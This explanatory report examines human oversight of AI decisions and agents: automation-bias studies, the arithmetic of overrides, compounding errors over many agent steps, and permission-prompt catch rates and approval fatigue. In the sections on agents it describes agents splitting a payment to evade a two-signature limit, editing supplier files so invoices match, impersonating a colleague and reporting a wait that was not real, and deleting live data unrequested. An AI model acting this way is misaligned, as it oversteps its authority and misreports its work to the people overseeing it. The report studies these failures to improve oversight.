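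Training in how AI fails does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

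Doctors who received only unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases averaged 73.3% across all six. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, they must have averaged about 62% on the three with planted errors.

Neither comparison shows how participants would have done without advice, so part of each drop may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-advice baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

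### Overriding good advice

A person can also reject a correct recommendation, and this mistake can look like independent judgment. In several experiments, people would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications, some with an AI that was right 75% of the time, some with one that was right 85% of the time and some with none. He reported that recruiters with the more accurate AI put in less time and effort, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel". The economist Jason Collins interprets the same data differently in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the less accurate AI and 74.4% with the more accurate one. Recruiters with the more accurate AI can't have been approving all its recommendations, because they would then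 have been right 85% of the time.

The recruiters could only choose whether to interview each applicant, so every override either corrected a mistake or created one. For accuracy to fall from 85% to 74.4%, their overrides must have created about 11 more mistakes per 100 applications than they corrected. Collins doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate, because it was small and the recruiters read slightly different descriptions of the two systems. The gap between the recruiters and the stronger AI is much larger than that difference.

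Doctors can also gain little from an AI that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, these doctors scored 76%, while those with conventional resources scored 74% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scores do not show whether doctors rejected good answers from GPT-4 or never received them.

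| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person deciding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Choosing applicants, weaker AI | 72.3% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Choosing applicants, stronger AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how people go wrong. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had seen only the X-ray. The researchers judged the radiologists and the AI against the answers of five experienced chest specialists.

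The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own assessments towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when the radiologist was unsure or the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

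Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In a model fitted to their answers, they gave their own judgment 0.87 of its proper weight and the AI's evidence only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence is strong enough to quadruple the odds. The correct estimate is 50%, but those weights would give about 30%.

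If radiologists had only underweighted the AI's advice, good advice would still have moved them closer to the truth, though not far enough. The harm came from also treating the AI's assessment as independent of their own. Both were based on the same X-ray, so radiologists had already taken much of the AI's information into account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correctly combining the two assessments would have lowered them.

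### Overrides that ignore the quality of the advice

Human review improves a system only if people override bad recommendations more readily than good ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people do this when an AI's advice is discriminatory, since preventing discrimination is one reason lawmakers want people to oversee AI. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that was either biased or designed to be fair. They report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

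Someone who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time when choosing between two equally popular options. This may be why the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that participants "largely ignored AI advice". The fair AI did reduce gender bias, but the improvement came from changing the AI, not from the people checking it. EU Policy Lab (2025) later concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

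Those participants may have known nothing that the AI did not. But knowledge that only the person has can still make decisions worse. Such knowledge is the usual argument for letting a person decide, as when the clerk in the invoice example knows about a damaged delivery.

Suppose an AI recommends paying 1,000 invoices, and 900 of those recommendations are right. A clerk knows from the warehouse that one supplier's goods often arrive damaged, though no file records this. The clerk therefore holds all 100 of that supplier's invoices. Of those deliveries, 40 were damaged and 60 were fine.

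The clerk's knowledge is valuable because it picks out a group in which 40% of the recommendations are wrong, compared with 10% overall. Yet holding the whole group fixes 40 errors and creates 60, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 880. When both kinds of mistake count equally, an override is worth making only if the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. The recommendations in this group are riskier than usual, but each is still more likely right than wrong.

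The same arithmetic helps explain why it matters so much in the meta-analyses which partner is stronger. This clerk catches 40% of bad payments (40 of 100) and raises false alarms on about 7% of good ones (60 of 900). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a clerk with those rates would improve accuracy, catching 80 errors per 1,000 invoices and creating about 53. Once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, the clerk lowers accuracy, even though the clerk is no worse at the job. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will lower accuracy unless they become more selective.

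However, accuracy is often the wrong measure for high-stakes work. If paying for damaged goods costs $2,000 and delaying a good payment costs $50, holding all 100 invoices saves $80,000 and costs $3,000, so the clerk was right to hold them. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. It is hard to tell from their meta-analysis how often people prevent such errors, because many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Checking the suspicious invoices would work better than either accepting or overriding the AI's decisions. A call to the warehouse about those 100 deliveries would catch the 40 errors and create none, bringing the total to 940.

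### Where people and AI did better together

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their X-rays read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two readers examine each X-ray. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

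Readers with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds, which readers may have missed earlier, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

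Colonoscopy trials also show an average gain from AI, as described earlier. The review includes one trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, though most of the additional growths were small. For now, colonoscopy still needs a person to guide the camera and decide what to remove.

These results are compatible with the steep drops among the mammogram readers and the doctors in Pakistan. A trial with planted errors measures what happens when the AI is wrong, while a trial in a working clinic also reflects how often it is wrong. The experienced readers studied by Dratsch and colleagues were right in 82% of cases after good suggestions and in 45.5% after bad ones. At those same rates, they would be right in about 64% of cases with an AI that is wrong half the time, and in about 80% with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

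People also did better than AI on some kinds of case. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists without AI were more accurate than the AI when the AI's estimate was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the radiologists' judgments and the AI's would have outperformed the AI alone. But given how the radiologists actually used the AI, it was usually best to leave a case entirely to either the radiologist or the AI.

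Results in open-ended diagnosis have improved since the first GPT-4 trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or work with it more collaboratively.

Doctors can also get better at rejecting bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage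 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations. The doctors used their final say better when they were warned which recommendations to doubt, but in this trial the warnings also came from AI.

Neither the breast screening trial nor the trial of colour ratings included a group in which the AI decided alone. They show that AI or warnings improved people's decisions, but not whether people improved the AI's. Of the 451 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for their 2026 analysis, only 54 also measured the AI by itself. One trial of 900 people with diabetes tested an AI that screened for eye disease without a specialist. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, and met the targets that the US regulator had agreed in advance.

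## What changes when the AI takes many steps?

The experiments described so far mostly tested people on one decision at a time. An agent makes dozens of decisions in a row, and one serious error can spoil the whole task. A reviewer who is accurate enough to check a single recommendation may therefore not be accurate enough to check a long sequence of them.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent takes n steps, each with probability p of a serious error, and a reviewer catches a share d of those errors. At any one step, an error gets past the reviewer with probability p(1 − d). The chance that nothing gets past at that step is 1 − p(1 − d), and raising this to the power n gives the chance that nothing gets past in the whole task. The chance that at least one serious error gets through is therefore

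1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

The invoice task has about 50 steps. If 1% of steps go seriously wrong, the formula gives these risks for that task and for a shorter and a longer one:

| Steps | No review | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 35% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 82.4% | 18.1% |

Researchers found that people who approved an agent's actions one by one had a catch rate of 13.6%, which barely reduces the risk. A catch rate of 90% reduces it a lot, but a reviewer with that rate still misses at least one serious error in almost a fifth of 200-step tasks. To keep the risk below 1% in the 50-step task, the reviewer would have to catch about 98% of errors. For a given number of steps, the risk depends only on the product p(1 − d), so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors is as safe without a reviewer as the original agent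 is with a reviewer who catches 90%.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that errors occur independently. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a similar assumption fitted test results well. In that model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

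Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot prove this. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the failure rate will seem to decline even if it is constant within each task. In Zhao's experiments, two models became less accurate on the same opening steps when the task required twice as many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model, not an established law, because real failures cluster.

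Agents also fix some of their mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of successful runs on command-line tasks included at least one error that the agent recovered from. The p in the formula should therefore count only errors that the agent doesn't fix.

The reviewer's misses may not be independent either. One clerk might catch 90% of errors every day, while another catches everything on nine days out of ten and approves everything unread on the tenth. Both catch 90% on average. The erratic clerk lets at least one error through in about 4% of tasks, compared with 4.9% for the steady clerk, but is more likely to let several through in the same task.

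Correlated misses do more damage when a company relies on a second reviewer. If two clerks each catch 90% of errors and miss the rest independently, only 1% of errors get past both, and the risk over 50 steps falls to 0.5%. If both read the same misleading summary from the agent, they may miss the same errors, which would leave the risk at 4.9%.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a clerk answers 1,000 permission prompts, 10 of them for bad actions, and stops 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. That is 9 bad actions and about 49 good ones, so fewer than one in six of the actions stopped is bad. If the agent improves until only one prompt in 1,000 is for a bad action, and the clerk's rates stay the same, fewer than 2% of the actions stopped will be bad.

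People tend to overlook this effect of rarity, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to software that watches for computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log entries a day, 20 of them from attacks. If the software detected every attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about the alarms.

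That expectation was a guess, but other research supports it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies of the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms made operators trust an alarm less and respond to it more slowly and less often. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings that were right 80% of the time helped people detect road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, where the mistakes included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

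A permission prompt is also a kind of alarm, and in the example 99% of prompts are for good actions. The clerk's colleagues similarly see about five needless delays for every error caught, and they may press the clerk to stop fewer payments. But as with the damaged deliveries, the stops can still be worthwhile when a bad payment does far more harm than a delay.

### When is it worth reading a prompt?

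Catching a bad payment saves the company money, but the clerk bears the cost of reading. Let c be what it costs the clerk to read one prompt, and L the loss that the clerk personally bears if a bad action goes through. Approving without reading costs the clerk pL on average. Reading costs c plus p(1 − d)L, because some errors get through anyway. Reading therefore pays for the clerk only when

p × d × L > c

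Suppose reading a prompt takes a minute of the clerk's time, worth 50 cents, and lets the clerk catch 90% of errors. If 1% of actions are bad, reading is worthwhile for the clerk only when a bad payment costs the clerk more than about $56. A company that loses $5,000 from each bad payment saves $45 on average each time the clerk reads a prompt. But if a bad payment costs the clerk only an unpleasant hour, worth $20, reading saves the clerk an average of 18 cents and takes 50 cents' worth of time. Even a clerk who isn't lazy, tired or biased towards the machine therefore does better by approving everything unread.

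The condition also means that poor checking can sustain itself, because people who rarely find errors have less reason to look. For a clerk who catches only 13.6% of errors, reading is worthwhile only if the personal loss exceeds about $368. If the agent makes a tenth as many errors, either threshold rises tenfold. The company would still gain $4.50 per prompt from careful reading, but the clerk would have even less reason to do it.

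*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this conflict into a fuller model, in which a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The "verification surplus" is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times what the worker gains from redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. In the model, a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can determine whether a worker checks the AI's work or approves everything. A better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they stop checking. These results are mathematical and don't come from observing workplaces.

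*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) similarly argues that computer users ignore security advice because the effort of following it usually outweighs the direct harm they would suffer from attacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programmers who skim an agent's changes. It describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious, as the condition predicts. But nearly all such evidence comes from people reviewing suggestions, and researchers have rarely tested whether the condition holds for agents that act by themselves.

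A company could try to raise L by holding the clerk responsible for bad payments. That works in the formula, but imposing accountability on pilots in the simulator experiments described earlier made no significant difference to their performance.

### Errors that no single prompt shows

Each serious error discussed so far occurred in a single step, where a careful reader could find it. An agent can also go wrong even when every step looks reasonable on its own.

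Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025. Human annotators, working from AI drafts, marked the decisive error in each run. The median run lasted 27 steps, and in half of the runs the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of failures, was that the agent acted on a false assumption it had not checked.

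In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until the agent tried to save the work at step 23. Someone approving each step would have seen a series of sensible requests to write web pages.

The invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake by assuming early on that two suppliers with similar names are one company. Every later match, file edit and payment would fit that assumption. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the results of such errors as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

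Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Suppose the company requires a second signature on payments over $10,000, and the bank's system rejects a $24,000 payment because it has only one. The agent sends three payments of $8,000 instead. Each goes to the right supplier and is within the limit, but together they pay out $24,000 without the required second signature.

An agent's goal can also drift. An agent meant to pay only invoices whose bank details match the supplier files may start to treat the match itself as the goal, and edit the files until every invoice matches. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls this specification drift, in which an agent optimises an imperfect measure of progress and moves away from what its user wanted.

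Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI annotate 95 failed runs and recorded drift in 36. They also describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person asked to approve the renaming might well have refused, but the message and the waiting would have been harder to question.

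These errors limit what step-by-step review can achieve. If 30% of serious errors are invisible in any single prompt, even a perfect reader catches only 70% of them, and the risk of missing at least one over 50 steps is about 14%.

Reading the whole trace gives a reviewer a better chance of catching an error. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, though agents seldom acted on it. The AI that annotated the traces knew each run had failed, so this evidence may have been harder to notice at the time. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI monitor partial traces without telling it the outcome. It recognised only 18% of the runs that were already past recovery, or 29% when it also had the task's requirements, and it almost never raised the alarm while a run could still be recovered. The study did not test people on the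 same traces.

### Every step, chosen points or only the end

If neither single prompts nor a long trace makes errors easy to find, the timing of checks matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing images. On most tasks, participants checked the work only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked.

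Participants usually began by checking whether the final result was right. If it was wrong, they usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent how to correct the first bad step, and waited while it redid the rest. They failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. Three of these were in a cooking game, where they saw the agent carry on and expected it to correct itself.

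Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints to minimise the user's expected time. For each possible gap between checks, the model adds a fixed time for confirming to the expected time for diagnosing, correcting and redoing work, which depends on the probability that the first error falls at each step. It works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from every position. It can use different error rates for different steps, and it places more checks where the agent is less reliable.

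When errors are rare and all steps are alike, a simpler calculation comes close. Let k be the number of steps between checks, a the time to confirm, and r the time to diagnose and redo one step. An error falls halfway between two checks on average, so the cost per step is about a/k + prk/2, which is lowest when

k = √(2a / pr)

In one of their simulations, confirming took 10 seconds, diagnosing a step took 3 and redoing it took 10. The best gap between checks was about 12 steps with a 1% error rate, which means four checks in the invoice task, and about 4 steps with a 9% error rate.

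They then tested the model on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent, with checks either at the points the model chose or only at the end. The model's checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The failed runs studied by Zhao and colleagues usually went wrong early, so real agents may make more of the early errors for which checkpoints save the most time.

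The experiment measured speed and provides little evidence about how well people catch rare errors. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. The simulated agents were right only 87.5% to 93% of the time at each step, so they would complete about a third of their tasks without an error. With a more reliable agent, there would be less rework to avoid.

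No participants checked every step in that experiment, but the researchers simulated a range of checking frequencies. Total time was lowest at an intermediate frequency, because too few checks led to long repairs and too many wasted time on confirmation. Frequent checks may also be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then became less so. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. This result depends on the assumed fatigue, so it shows that frequent checks can be less safe but not how often they are.

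Checking only at the end takes the least attention while the agent works, but it leaves the longest history to search. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested an automated tool for finding the step where a failed coding run first went wrong. The tool found 19% to 26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those in the middle. When it was wrong, it usually blamed a step after the actual error. A person who makes the same mistake would correct a symptom and leave the original error in place.

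Under Zhou and colleagues' model, the recommended schedule for a simulated 16-step task was a single check at the end once the agent was right 99% of the time at each step. This saves time if the agent can redo the work, but a clerk who checks only after the last invoice will discover a theft after the money has gone. The model accounts only for time and assumes that the user always recognises an error at a checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

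One way to choose those actions is to compare the cost of an error with the cost of asking. Under the rule in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should ask a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of asking. If a wrong payment would cost $5,000 and asking costs 50 cents, R is 10,000, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure. If a mistake in a summary would cost $5, the agent need only be 90% sure. The rule assumes that the person gives the right answer and that the agent knows how likely it is to be wrong. The second assumption is doubtful when the agent is acting on a false premise.

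Some users already choose which steps to review based on the consequences. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes one who kept a single standing rule for an agent's outbound work, "nothing sends without a human", and took part only in deciding whether to send. Other users objected when an agent asked again about steps they had already approved.

In the invoice task, the equivalent would be one check before the first transfer, showing all fifteen payments together with every change to a supplier's file. A clerk could then notice three payments to the same supplier, or one bank account under two names, which fifteen separate prompts would hide. The list would still need to include the agent's assumptions. If the agent had mistakenly merged two suppliers, a list of only the final names and amounts would make them look like one company with several bills.

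## Do people stop dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

The 13.6% catch rate used above comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Until then, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had shown most users a permission prompt before it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic wanted to know how often an average user would refuse a dangerous action.

### One dangerous command per session

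Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

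The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An automated check that Anthropic offers in place of the approval prompts stopped 89% of the same commands, including 137 of the 143 that the testers stopped.

People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. But fatigue can't explain why testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to tire. It may not explain all of the later decline either. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

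The announcement also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code's real users reject about 3% of all requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they were almost six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts.

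### Would people be more careful with their own work?

The testers could reasonably assume that the test environment held nothing worth protecting, and they were right. Their personal loss from a bad action was close to zero, so under the formula for when a prompt is worth reading, approving everything unread was the sensible choice. A developer whose command might delete a customer database has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

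Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the same announcement that made the automated check the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. If some testers missed the danger because they didn't understand a command, they would need a different remedy from testers who were careless.

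Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The action they blocked least often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would call dangerous and 88% of participants allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

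In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. Some of the bad requests looked innocent. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it has filled with raw invoice rows. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

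Volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description stopped 45% of the bad requests. Another group saw the user's original rule, the exact action and the earlier steps that explained its consequences, and stopped 76%. This group also took longer over each decision (a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16) and rejected more of the good requests.

| Experiment | People | Requests each | Share that were bad | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
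|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Varied, some over 50 | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action approved | 34 | 18 | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 12 | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 | 12 | 50% | 76% | 14.2% |

Neither experiment replicates Anthropic's. At least a third of the requests were bad, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble, and the luggage searches showed that people miss far more of what they are looking for when it is rare. A dozen or so requests are also too few to tire anyone. The same people would probably catch less in daily use. Still, the results suggest that people can often recognise a bad action when they are looking for one and the prompt gives them enough information.

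### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The company gave a figure of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026 and has not explained the difference.

When most actions are safe, a high approval rate is weak evidence that people are careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million actions by many companies' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An AI model classified the actions, and a reversible action can still be a bad one, but the figure suggests that most approvals are correct whether or not anyone reads the prompt.

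Users rejected 39% of plans, so they are willing to refuse an agent's proposals. They see a plan once, in language they can compare with their request, whereas permission prompts come in quick succession and may show a line of code.

The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% who allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

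Some of these users were being sensible, since an agent confined to an isolated computer can do little damage. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because the sample includes only cases that went wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to mishandled files.

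Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

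This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Anthropic did not report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so the figures don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where mistakes are serious, so they would contain more serious harm even if the reviewers were as good as the check.

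### Do people stop reading?

Many people admit that they approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after the requests started to look alike.

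About 77% of them said they checked requests more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on the requests that seem riskiest is reasonable, and is similar to the strategy Moray and Inagaki recommended for people monitoring several things. But it fails when the risk isn't apparent, as with the ordinary-looking file of invoice rows.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who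 didn't (70% compared with 43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the danger may not make people more careful, though the survey can't establish causation.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used review records instead of self-reports, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The rise was more closely associated with a reviewer's experience than with the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

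Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they have no measure of the code's quality and cannot rule out that it improved. They rely on the drop in comments, which is not decisive because better code would also draw fewer comments. Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions they looked at, far below the 97% approval rate for prompts.

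Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that showing people fewer prompts would solve the problem. A second group saw only ten prompts, including all seven for overreaching actions, and blocked 53.9% of those actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Including the actions that their rules settled automatically, this group blocked only 39.6% of overreaching actions.

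The session was short, so it can't show whether cutting hundreds of prompts to ten would help a tired developer. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. But the study does show that people who ask to be consulted don't necessarily think more about the question when it comes.

### From approving to supervising

The fall in manual approvals can be interpreted more favourably, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions behind them. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

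Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience with it. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work while they watch and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to on the loop.

The two trends fit this account but don't establish it. Anthropic reports both by users' experience level, without showing that the people who switched off approvals were the ones who interrupted more. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. New users started with approvals because that was the default, so some of the change may be people finding the setting they would have preferred from the start.

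Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, about two thirds mentioned an agent that had misunderstood the task, and only a third mentioned a risky or destructive command.

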